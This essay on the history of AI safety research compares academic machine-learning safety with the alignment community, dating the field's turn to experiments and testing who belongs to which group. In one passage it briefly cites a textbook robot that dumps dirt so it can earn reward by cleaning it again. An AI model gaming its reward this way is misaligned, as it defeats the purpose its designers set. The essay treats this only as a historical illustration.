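# When AI Safety Research Became Empirical: Academic Machine Learning and the Alignment Community Compared

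## The question and the two research groups

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce the harms that artificial intelligence systems cause. It includes arguments and mathematics about machines that nobody has built yet, as well as experiments on machines that people already use. Histories of the field usually describe a move from theory to experiment, but they give different dates for it. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, contrasts the "largely theoretical work pre-2014" with the growing amount of experimental work that followed. *What just happened?*, an August 2026 essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, dates a "partial paradigm shift" to about the time the company was founded in late 2015. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, picks out 2020, when practical safety work on existing systems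 became popular after a few years of slow growth.

By then, university researchers had been running experiments on related problems for years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the study of attacks on learning systems to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a junk email would get it past a spam filter while leaving it readable. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave a method for working out what an expert is trying to achieve by watching them do a task, such as driving.

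If work of this sort counts as AI safety research, the usual dates for when the field became empirical are at least ten years too late. Excluding it would require a reason, since the same topics are now common in the safety literature. The usual dates may still be right for one group of researchers if a different group ran the early experiments.

A similar dispute has already taken place inside universities. Many papers on fooling learning systems date the field from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. A leading image-recognition program then misidentified them, labelling one set of assorted pictures as ostriches. Biggio and Roli call the resulting start date, 2014, a misconception. They argue that the newcomers were rediscovering, on a newer kind of program,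 what security researchers had already largely explored.

### Some vocabulary

Machine learning means getting a program to do a task by fitting it to examples instead of writing out the rules. Burden notes that most such programs learn to minimise a "loss", a number that measures how badly their outputs match the examples. A classifier is a machine learning program that sorts inputs into categories, such as junk and legitimate mail.

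In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function, the rule that sets the reward, is easy to get wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example about a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for the act of cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up.

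One response is to stop writing reward functions by hand. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described one way to do this, inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. It "flips the problem", as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it, by starting from an agent's observed behaviour and trying to recover the reward function behind it. Reward learning is a broader term that includes inferring rewards from people's comparisons and corrections as well as their demonstrations.

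A language model predicts the next word of a text, using patterns from its training data. Large models turned out to be more capable than this suggests. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could add numbers, summarise documents and hold a conversation, but getting it to do so took specialised skill. *Diary of a Doomer* says this practical difficulty, more than any worry about catastrophe, got ordinary AI researchers interested in alignment.

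"Safety" and "alignment" overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. Burden calls a system aligned if its behaviour fits what some particular party values, whether that party is one person, an organisation or all of humanity. Safety is broader, because an aligned system can still cause harm. A driving system can have exactly the aims its makers want and still crash in snow because its training data contained none, and an obedient system can do great damage if its owner wants it to. How much broader safety is remains disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and they argue that this view fits badly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. The dispute affects the dates, because a broad definition includes much old university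 work that a strict one would exclude.

### The two groups, and where they met

Academic machine-learning safety is work on the reliability and safe behaviour of learning systems, done mainly in universities. Its researchers publish at peer-reviewed conferences on machine learning and robotics, and at security workshops such as AISec, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. They worry mostly about existing systems. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, or data that is corrupted or unlike the rest. Other papers dealt with deliberate attacks, or with agents that must learn without doing anything dangerous in the process. The review left out web forums, so it covers the academic side by design. Funding comes largely from the same sources as for other computer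 science. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, all at Berkeley, for example, thank the American defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, along with a less conventional funder, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

The alignment community developed outside academic machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Both men worried that a machine much cleverer than people could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction, possibly causing human extinction. Much of the community's discussion was, and still is, on the web forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community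 from outside, Ahmed and colleagues describe it as several overlapping communities that have merged into one, with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They list effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good, among its founding ideas.

That movement also supplies much of the money. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the most prominent funder is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Relations with the universities were cool for a long time. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the community off as "very fringe". The indifference was mutual. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside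 academia why they did not publish at the usual machine-learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) makes the two groups harder to tell apart. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, launched it in August 2016 with a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Its members were academics from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, including Pieter Abbeel, who had written the 2004 paper on learning from experts. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) gives the centre's focus as value alignment, which means training machines to understand what a human really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming. The proposed topics ranged from inverse reinforcement learning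 on text and video to how a machine should handle partly defined words like "health" and "death".

Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for safety work within machine learning and AI at large, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016). Its staff knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI than Russell. He had roughly $280,000 from DARPA, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of that was already committed, and he estimated that the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical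 advisers. CHAI was therefore staffed as a university centre, but its main funder came from the alignment community.

Company laboratories mixed the two groups further. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper proposed experiments on five kinds of accident in learning systems and acknowledged a "large and diverse literature" in machine learning on related issues. It distinguished its empirical study of practical problems from the work of the "Futurist Community", in which it included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. It described MIRI's work as being at "a more philosophical level". Yet one of the six, Paul Christiano, had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several papers of the mathematical kind that MIRI favoured.

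A year later Christiano was at OpenAI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project with Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained agents by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. The paper states that its algorithm follows the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and presents the step up to much harder tasks as its own contribution. Companies and universities were already working together before this. Szegedy worked at Google, and his co-authors came from New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook as well as Google. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was later among the main developers of OpenAI's first GPT model.

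### The priority claim

The claim in question is that academic machine-learning safety was empirical before the alignment community was. Call it the priority claim. It rests on four premises:

- **P1.** Academic work on robustness, anomaly detection and reward learning was experimental by an early date. (Robustness is how well a program keeps working on unusual or hostile inputs. Anomaly detection is recognising inputs unlike those in the training data.)
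- **P2.** That work was safety research.
- **P3.** The alignment community was mainly theoretical until a later date.
- **P4.** The two groups are distinct enough to have separate dates.

All four can be doubted.

P1 looks the safest because nobody disputes that people attacked real spam filters, but it is less clear for university work on rewards, much of which mixes proof with experiment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, for example, prove three theorems about a game between a human and a robot and then test an algorithm in a simulated grid world. Whether such a paper counts as experimental depends on how much its conclusions rely on the experiment.

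P2 is easier to challenge, because someone who attacked a spam filter in 2004 may simply have wanted a better spam filter. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included a paper in their review only if its stated motivation included a clear need for safe AI algorithms, and some of the early work might well fail that test. If it does, the universities' early experiments were about something other than safety, though safety researchers later found them useful.

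P3 overgeneralizes from the community's best-known members. Burden's phrase "largely theoretical" allows for exceptions before 2014. Some researchers also kept doing theory afterwards. Burden's example is MIRI, which continued to look for mathematical frameworks while others turned to neural networks. A community can also become more experimental because experimenters join it, even if none of the theorists change how they work.

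Christiano's career and CHAI's accounts are enough to raise the question of whether the two groups were separate (P4). If they were one loose network, the priority claim does not compare two distinct groups.

The candidate dates below mark different kinds of events. Some mark an early paper, others mark a change in what a whole group was doing, and the last marks a rise in popularity among AI researchers in general.

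| Whose work | Candidate date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic machine learning | 2004 | Researchers trick spam filters that learn from examples | Biggio and Roli |
| Academic machine learning | 2004 | A method recovers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Academic and company machine learning | 2013–14 | Barely visible changes to photographs fool image classifiers | Szegedy and colleagues |
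| Alignment community | After 2014 | Experiments increase after a largely theoretical period | Burden |
| Alignment community | About 2015–16 | OpenAI opens; *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* follows | *What just happened?* |
| AI safety within mainstream AI research | From 2020 | Practical safety work surges with large language models | *Diary of a Doomer* |

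## What counts as empirical work and what counts as a turn

The candidate dates range from 2004 to 2020, partly because people disagree about who did what and when, and partly because they mean different things by "empirical" and "turn".

### Five grades of work

People in the alignment community tend to sort research by the researcher's daily work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a guide from a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, places most projects on a spectrum from empirical research, which means experimenting with current systems, to theoretical research, which means conceptual and mathematical work on how to make future systems safe. This distinction is useful for choosing a career but less useful for dating a field's empirical turn, since a paper can take months of programming and still rest its conclusion on a proof.

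For dating, it helps more to ask what could overturn a paper's main claim. If the result of an experiment or measurement could do it, the paper is empirical. If only a flaw in the reasoning could do it, the paper is theoretical. This test gives five grades of work:

1. *Proof or argument.* The paper proves a theorem or reasons about a concept. An experiment might show that the assumptions fit no real system, which makes the theorem less useful, but only an error in the reasoning makes it wrong.
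2. *Illustrative simulation.* The authors program the situation their theorem describes and watch it behave as predicted. If it did anything else, they would look for a bug.
3. *Toy experiment.* The authors test a hypothesis on a small, simplified system, and the answer could go either way.
4. *Measurement on leading models.* The authors run a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks, or take some other measurement on the best systems of their day.
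5. *Study of people or systems in use.* The evidence comes from human participants, or from systems that businesses or the public already rely on.

The simplest work that counts as empirical is a toy experiment, a small simulation whose result could contradict the researchers' prediction. Suppose a theorem shows that a robot unsure of its owner's wishes will always ask before acting, provided that asking takes no time or effort. Simulating the robot under exactly those conditions illustrates the theorem without testing it. If asking is made slow and annoying, the theorem no longer applies, and a nearly identical program can test a prediction that the robot will still ask before doing anything expensive. A single paper may contain both kinds of simulation, which is one reason Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' mix of proof and simulation is hard to classify.

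Some researchers would count more work as empirical. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define empirical machine learning as systematic investigation through "simulations, experimentation, and observation". They stress that it deals with programs running on physical computers, and that these programs are usually more complex than the algorithms on paper. This is a fair point, because a simulation can expose something that the proof left out. But most illustrative simulations are very unlikely to contradict the theory they illustrate, and counting them as empirical would reclassify a good deal of theoretical work as experimental.

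A model counts as "leading" if it was among the best available at the time of the study. The image classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013 are weak by current standards, but they met that test, so the paper belongs with measurements on leading models. Otherwise, all older work would move down the scale as the technology improved.

The grades also don't measure quality. A careful toy experiment can support its conclusion better than a benchmark score from the newest model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares four benchmarks and finds that they rank models' safety differently. Of the 40 benchmarks at the core of that survey, 24 score only safety, so a system might do well on them by being too cautious to be useful. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, argues that their designers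 overlook what safety engineers have learned over decades about modelling and measuring risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting every result alongside the claim it supports. A grader must likewise identify a paper's claim before deciding what would overturn it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence about a system's safety into seven kinds. It lists "empirical" evidence, which covers tests and user studies, separately from "operational" evidence. This division suits a company that must justify releasing a product. Here both kinds count as empirical, because facts about the system or its users could prove the researchers wrong in either case.

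### What the word does not mean

Using machine learning does not make a paper empirical. Herrmann and colleagues place machine learning between the formal and the empirical sciences, and point out that many of its researchers are used to proving things about abstract objects. A proof that a learning algorithm will eventually find the right answer is theory, no matter how often engineers use the algorithm. A study of whether drivers heed a car's warnings is empirical, even if the car uses no machine learning.

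Empirical work need not be practical. In *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) defend experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application. For example, training a hundred small networks to find out when they memorise their data could refute a hypothesis without improving any product.

Nakkiran and Belkin complain that the top conferences undervalue such work, which gives researchers little incentive to produce or submit it. This also makes peer-reviewed publication a poor proxy for whether work is empirical, since those conferences accept many theorems and may reject good experiments. An experiment posted on LessWrong still counts as empirical work, though it may be worse for not having been refereed. The distinction between empirical and peer-reviewed work matters for the alignment community because much of its work appeared on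 forums.

Empirical work need not be rigorous. Herrmann and colleagues argue that most comparisons between methods come from papers introducing a new one, and that the set-up usually favours the new method. They cite a study of methods for predicting survival times in which almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank, depending on the choice of datasets, performance measures and ways of combining the scores. A paper whose method comes out ahead in such a comparison is still empirical by the test used here, because a fairer experiment could overturn its claim, and later experiments have often overturned such claims. Exploratory work, in which researchers probe a system without a hypothesis and report what they find, also counts as empirical because others can check whether it happens again.

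Histories of the field often treat the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a landmark of the empirical period. *Concrete Problems* called for experiments, but it used argument to support its main claim, that the problems it listed were real and worth working on. It therefore ranks with proofs and arguments on the scale above. Counting it as empirical work would credit a community with experiments it had only planned. An agenda of this kind is better evidence about a turn, because it records what researchers thought they ought to be doing and why.

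### Three thresholds for a turn

A turn is a lasting change in how a named community normally makes progress. At least three events could mark its date:

- **First experiment:** the year in which a member of the community first publishes empirical work.
- **Majority:** the year from which more than half of the community's papers are empirical, and stay so.
- **Accepted reason:** the year in which the community has both stated a reason for preferring experiments and come to accept it.

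An invented field shows how far apart these can fall. The table gives its yearly output.

| Year | Proofs and arguments | Illustrative simulations | Empirical papers | Empirical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 30% |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 16 | 40% |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 26 | 52% |
| 7 | 17 | 7 | 36 | 60% |
| 8 | 18 | 6 | 56 | 70% |

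Suppose that in year 4 a well-known member of the field writes an essay arguing that its theorems assume conditions no real system meets, so people should test their ideas instead. Most colleagues ignore it. In year 8 the main conference tells its reviewers to expect an experiment in every paper, for the reason the essay gave. A historian could defend dating the turn to year 2, when the first experiment appeared, to year 6, when most papers included one, or to year 8, when the field accepted the reason for them.

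The dates also depend on the definition of "empirical". If the illustrative simulations count, the field was running experiments in year 1 and had an empirical majority by year 5. Theorists produced 18 papers in year 8, the same number as in year 1, and their share fell from 90% to under a quarter only because so many experimenters had joined the field.

The case for experiments took time to win acceptance in machine learning. In the editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science* (1988), Pat Langley argued that most learning algorithms were "too complex for formal analysis", so the field would need experiments for the foreseeable future. He thought the field was well placed to run them because its researchers, like physicists and chemists but unlike astronomers, can control many of the conditions. By 2006, according to Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*,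 a paper at a major conference typically needed a large experimental section, full of tables and ending in a statistical test. Drummond thought that the field had adopted experiments but ignored most of Langley's advice.

In a 2022 forum discussion, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the "vast majority" of the technical work still needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover was empirical. Others in the discussion disagreed strongly. Her comment is good evidence that some people in the community preferred empirical work by then, but rather weak evidence that the community as a whole did.

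### How economists dated theirs

Economists have debated the same question about their own field, with better data. For *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2013) skimmed 748 articles from three leading American journals, covering one year from each decade since the 1960s. Hamermesh sorted them by method into five types: pure theory, theory with simulation, studies of existing data, studies of data the researchers had assembled themselves, and experiments. Like the grades above, this scheme gives theory with simulation its own category. The table combines the last three types as "empirical".

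| Year | Pure theory | Theory with simulation | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 50.7% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| 1973 | 54.6% | 4.2% | 41.2% |
| 1983 | 57.6% | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| 1993 | 32.4% | 7.3% | 60.3% |
| 2003 | 28.9% | 11.1% | 60.0% |
| 2011 | 19.1% | 8.8% | 72.1% |

On these figures, empirical papers became the majority sometime between 1983 and 1993 and have remained so. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (Hamermesh, 2025) added the 2024 articles and found that pure theory had stopped declining. By then, more than half of all papers used experiments or data their authors had collected.

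Economists often call this change the "empirical turn". Backhouse and Cherrier (2017), in *The age of the applied economist*, object that Hamermesh's figures come from three prestigious journals and so show only that empirical work gained prestige. Economists had been doing a great deal of it since at least the start of the twentieth century, on subjects such as farming, labour and business cycles. They published much of it in books, bank journals and research institute reports, which a survey of top journals would miss. A bibliographic study of labour economics from 1965 to 1983 found that the empirical share never fell below 71%, even when theory was supposedly at its height. Backhouse and Cherrier call the roughly thirty years of theory's dominance "an exceptional interlude".

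Biddle and Hamermesh (2017), in *Theory and Measurement*, support part of this picture. They coded applied microeconomics articles from the top five journals and found that the field was mostly non-mathematical after the Second World War, then shared a consensus from the 1960s to the early 1990s on using mathematical models to generate and test hypotheses. Some applied economists then moved away from theory, so the "turn" was partly a return to earlier practice.

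A much larger count shows that the date when empirical papers became the majority depends heavily on the choice of journals. *Economic Research Evolves* (Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues, 2017) used a machine-learning classifier to sort 134,892 papers from 80 journals. When every paper counted equally, the empirical share was already about 50% in 1980, stayed there until 1995 and then rose to a little over 60%. When papers in the journals most cited by leading journals were given more weight, the share rose from about a third in the early 1980s to over 55%. Most of the change happened within subfields, and labour and development economics had empirical majorities from the start.

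Changes in prestige come closest to the accepted-reason threshold. The American Economic Association gives the John Bates Clark Medal to outstanding young economists, and its members saw the first five winners as theorists. In 1958, after complaints, a committee asked a sample of young economists whether to create a second medal for applied work. Backhouse and Cherrier report that 32 of the 35 said yes, but the Association never created one. By 1993 the citation for that year's winner, Lawrence Summers, credited empirical research with having "restored the primacy of actual economies over abstract models". Angrist and colleagues measure esteem by citations instead, and find that the average empirical paper caught up with the average theoretical one only around 2000.

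Historians date the empirical turn in economics differently because there are so many possible markers for it. In *Is there really an empirical turn in economics?*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Cherrier lists proposals for the period just after the war, the early 1980s, the mid-1990s and the 2010s. She suggests that dating the change "might be a meaningless task" and prefers to call it an "applied" turn, in which economists came to combine theory and data to work on practical questions. Other historians still call it an empirical turn. A contribution to ESHET's *Fifteen years after the Global Financial Crisis*, a collection of abstracts from a 2023 conference on the history of economic thought, uses research on inequality as a case study and concludes that economics did have an empirical turn, beginning in the 1970s.

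Economics resembles AI safety fairly closely. In both fields, historians focus mostly on a theoretical group, while people in less celebrated subfields go on running experiments. But nobody doubted that labour economists were economists. According to P2, someone attacking spam filters in 2004 was a safety researcher, and the economics literature cannot settle whether that is true.

### Turning and beginning

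Labour economics also suggests an objection to the priority claim. It makes no sense to ask when a field turned empirical if it was mostly empirical for as long as anyone has measured it. Academic machine-learning safety may be such a field. The researchers who attacked spam filters in 2004 worked in a discipline that had demanded performance tests since around the time of Langley's editorial, so their work on the subject had no earlier theoretical period to turn from. Only the alignment community, if P3 is right, could have turned empirical.

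The objection is correct about the word "turn", but it weakens the priority claim less than it might seem to. A community that was empirical from the start never turned empirical, but it can still have been empirical before another community. The objection does rule out comparing the first academic experiment with the year when experiments became the majority in the alignment community, which is an easy mistake to make. Each threshold has to be compared with the same threshold in the other community. For a field that began with experiments, the first two thresholds fall in the same year, and the third, the accepted reason, may be older than the field.

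## How to tell which community a researcher or paper belongs to

Comparing the two groups at each threshold requires knowing who belonged to which. P4, the premise that the groups are distinct enough to have separate dates, is easy to accept for the people who attacked spam filters in 2004 and had no visible connection with MIRI. It is harder to accept for the years around 2016 and 2017, when several of the best-known experimenters had ties to universities, companies and alignment organisations at once.

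### Membership before method

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn faced a similar difficulty in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which popularised "paradigm" as a term for the theories, methods and model solutions that a group of scientists share. In a 1969 postscript, he admitted that he had introduced the term circularly, defining a paradigm as what the members of a scientific community share and a scientific community as people who share a paradigm. To avoid this, he wrote, historians "can and should" identify the communities first, "without prior recourse to paradigms", and then study the members' behaviour to learn what they have in common.

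The order matters for P3, the premise that the alignment community was mainly theoretical until later. Suppose a historian defines the alignment community as the people who study advanced AI through argument and mathematics. Paul Christiano belongs to it while he writes mathematical papers and drops out in 2017, when he publishes an experiment. Anyone else who takes up experiments early drops out too, so the historian is bound to find that experiments came late or never, and P3 is true by definition. Defining academic safety research as experimental work would also make P1 true by definition, because it would leave out every academic who proved theorems.

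The alignment community can be defined by its institutions, as the group of researchers, organisations and funders that formed around MIRI, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and effective altruism, and that works on risks from very capable AI. This definition avoids circularity because it doesn't depend on whether its members prove theorems or run experiments.

Kuhn also suggested how to find a community's members. For a whole discipline such as chemistry, a historian can usually rely on degrees, professional societies and journals. Smaller specialities take more work. To identify members of the phage group (early molecular biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria), he would have looked at who attended special conferences, who received drafts before publication, who wrote to whom and who cited whom. He expected such communities to have about a hundred members, sometimes far fewer,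 and the ablest scientists to belong to several, either at once or one after another. Finding people in both groups is therefore not enough to refute P4.

### Five tests

Adapted to AI safety, Kuhn's suggestions give five tests:

1. Self-description: what do people say they work on?
2. Stated motive: what reason do they give for a piece of work?
3. Venue: where do they publish and discuss it?
4. Funding: who pays for it?
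5. Citation and co-authorship: whose work do they build on, and with whom do they write?

Kuhn thought that most scientists could say at once which community they belonged to. Safety researchers' answers are less useful, because they may mean "safety" in a broad sense or a narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a mismatch between the simple definition of AI safety and how researchers use the term. The mismatch is clearest for algorithmic bias, misinformation and privacy. Research on these topics aims to prevent harm from AI, but members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if it belonged to another field.

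A stated motive is more specific, but a paper can have two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Bostrom on the long-term importance of giving machines the right values, and mention self-driving cars and personal assistants in the same paragraph. The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes its subject as making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Its examples range from stop signs that a car fails to recognise to systems that seek power. Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical machine-learning researchers, which may have affected how much space they gave to each kind of risk.

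Posting on the Alignment Forum is good evidence that a researcher belongs to the alignment community. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), a report on a meeting at Stanford, the forum serves as a substitute for a journal because its moderators limit contributions to people they consider experts. Transformer reports that newcomers must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and that having a job in alignment is not enough. Publishing at a conference, however, is poor evidence that someone is outside the community, because much of its technical research appears at computer science conferences (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024). Avoiding conferences may not show much either. When researchers told Krueger why they avoided them, some said they did not know how to write conference papers and others said they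 were too busy.

Funding is a similarly weak sign of which community a researcher belongs to. Transformer reports that American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors worried about advanced AI. A researcher who takes such a donor's money may share the donor's outlook or may have found no other funder.

Co-authorship is probably the hardest of the five signs to misread, because writing a paper together usually takes months of contact. It misses people who read each other's work closely without collaborating. Citations would identify some of them, but people also cite work they reject or have barely read.

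### What the acknowledgements record

Acknowledgements are useful evidence because researchers write them at the time of the work, usually for reasons unrelated to the history of their field. In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list CHAI, Berkeley's Deep Drive Center, DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Future of Life Institute among their funders. Open Philanthropy, the alignment community's main funder, had provided CHAI's founding grant, so a reader who took CHAI for an ordinary university centre would miss this link to that community.

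The paper first appeared in June 2016, two months before CHAI launched, so the centre can hardly have prompted the research. The acknowledgement is better evidence that the alignment community's donors wanted to support an existing line of academic work.

Dan Hendrycks was at Berkeley when he wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. He held fellowships from the NSF and Open Philanthropy. His three co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. Two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and others five years earlier.

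Hendrycks and colleagues also thank 18 people for feedback. This list is close to the record of circulated drafts that Kuhn wanted. It includes Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning professor, and Florian Tramèr, an academic who studies attacks on learning systems. Also on it are Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded. So by 2021, at least one safety agenda had readers in both groups before publication.

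### The hard cases

The table applies the tests to six researchers and one institution. Some of the affiliations come from AI Watch, an online database of people and organisations in AI safety. It links Christiano to ten organisations and Stuart Russell to seven.

| Case | Evidence for academic machine-learning safety | Evidence for the alignment community | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Venue: academic conferences and a standard textbook. Funding: DARPA. | Motive: long-term risk, citing Bostrom. Funding: Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute. | Academic with alignment ties |
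| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Co-authors: Berkeley colleagues. Funding: NSF, DARPA. | Motive: as for Russell. Funding: CHAI, Future of Life Institute. | Academic with alignment ties |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Self-description: Berkeley affiliation on his papers. Motive: accidents with present systems. | Motive: long-term risk. Co-author: Christiano. | Both |
| Paul Christiano | Co-authors: machine-learning researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Affiliation: Berkeley. | Venue: LessWrong since 2010. Affiliations: MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy. | Alignment community with academic ties |
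| Dan Hendrycks | Funding: NSF. Draft readers: academics. | Funding: Open Philanthropy. Draft readers: alignment researchers. | Both |
| David Krueger | Self-description: professor of AI. Venue: machine-learning conferences. | Self-description: works on preventing an AI takeover. Venue: LessWrong. | Both |
| CHAI | Staff: professors at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. | Funding: founding grant from Open Philanthropy. Motive: value alignment. | Both from its founding |

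Every row has evidence on both sides, partly because the cases were chosen to be hard. For most people, the tests would all give the same answer. They would place Yudkowsky in the alignment community and leave out the researchers who fooled spam filters, since those researchers published in their own field and had no reason to mention superintelligence. The table shows that some people are on the boundary, but not how many.

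Criticising the alignment community does not make a researcher an outsider either. Krueger warned on LessWrong that some claims made there lead academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident. Hendrycks, who now directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model computes its answers, "misguided". Members of a scientific community can disagree even about basic questions. Kuhn pointed out that chemists in the early nineteenth century shared the laws that came out of Dalton's atomic theory but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed.

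Hadfield-Menell used one of the field's own results to criticise its narrowness. He and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, a machine that optimises only some of the things a person cares about eventually makes that person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps sacrificing the rest. Valenzuela and Harding report that at the Stanford meeting, Hadfield-Menell replaced the single person with a group whose members each care about something different. The same proof then implies that a system built without regard to one member will eventually harm that member. He took this as a reason to bring more kinds of people into AI development. Some of the audience doubted how well the assumptions fit real systems, especially the assumption that the things people care about are independent.

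A paper's date matters as much as its author in deciding which community it belongs to. Russell helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning around 2000 but began warning publicly about losing control of AI only in 2013. His later ties to the alignment community do not make the earlier paper part of its work. A sensible rule is to count people as members from the year they meet several of the tests, and to count them in both groups when the evidence supports it.

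### What sociologists have found

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community to the early 2000s and study four activities that hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to describe a close-knit group that shares jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. This is good evidence that the alignment community is a social group, not just a label for a set of opinions.

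The study by Ahmed and colleagues is weaker evidence for a sharp boundary, because they describe members spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, and they chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth. They also define an epistemic community partly by its shared methods of producing knowledge. This brings back some of the circularity in Kuhn's account, since a group that changed its methods might no longer count as the same community. Their evidence from forums and career programmes avoids this problem, because people can change how they do research and keep posting on the same forums.

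The most direct evidence on collaboration comes from *What holds AI safety together*, a post by social-science doctoral students at Columbia. They mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Academic and company authors formed distinct clusters, but chains of co-authors connected more than 95% of all the authors. The students also measured how often each author lay on the shortest chain between two others. Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than a tenth of the total but over 60% of the top quarter on this measure. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career.

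Some of the last result is to be expected, so it is weaker evidence for a few go-betweens than it may seem. An author with several papers in the collection has more chances to show a change of employer and more co-authors to link. The clusters are also not quite the right ones for P4, since they separate universities from companies, and the alignment community has members in both.

The students picked the papers by hand to represent what practitioners see as the canon, and checked the selection against reading lists that included LessWrong's and CHAI's. One commenter estimated that adding the papers listed by research fellowships and similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students accepted that fellows who list their universities as affiliations might make universities look more central than they are. Such a canon will tend to leave out academic robustness research that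 the alignment community never took up, which is the work most likely to lie outside the network.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the division between AI safety and AI ethics using a much larger collection, 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side. Their "safety" category includes both robustness and existential risk, so it merges the two groups that P4 is meant to separate. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the alignment community's work appears.

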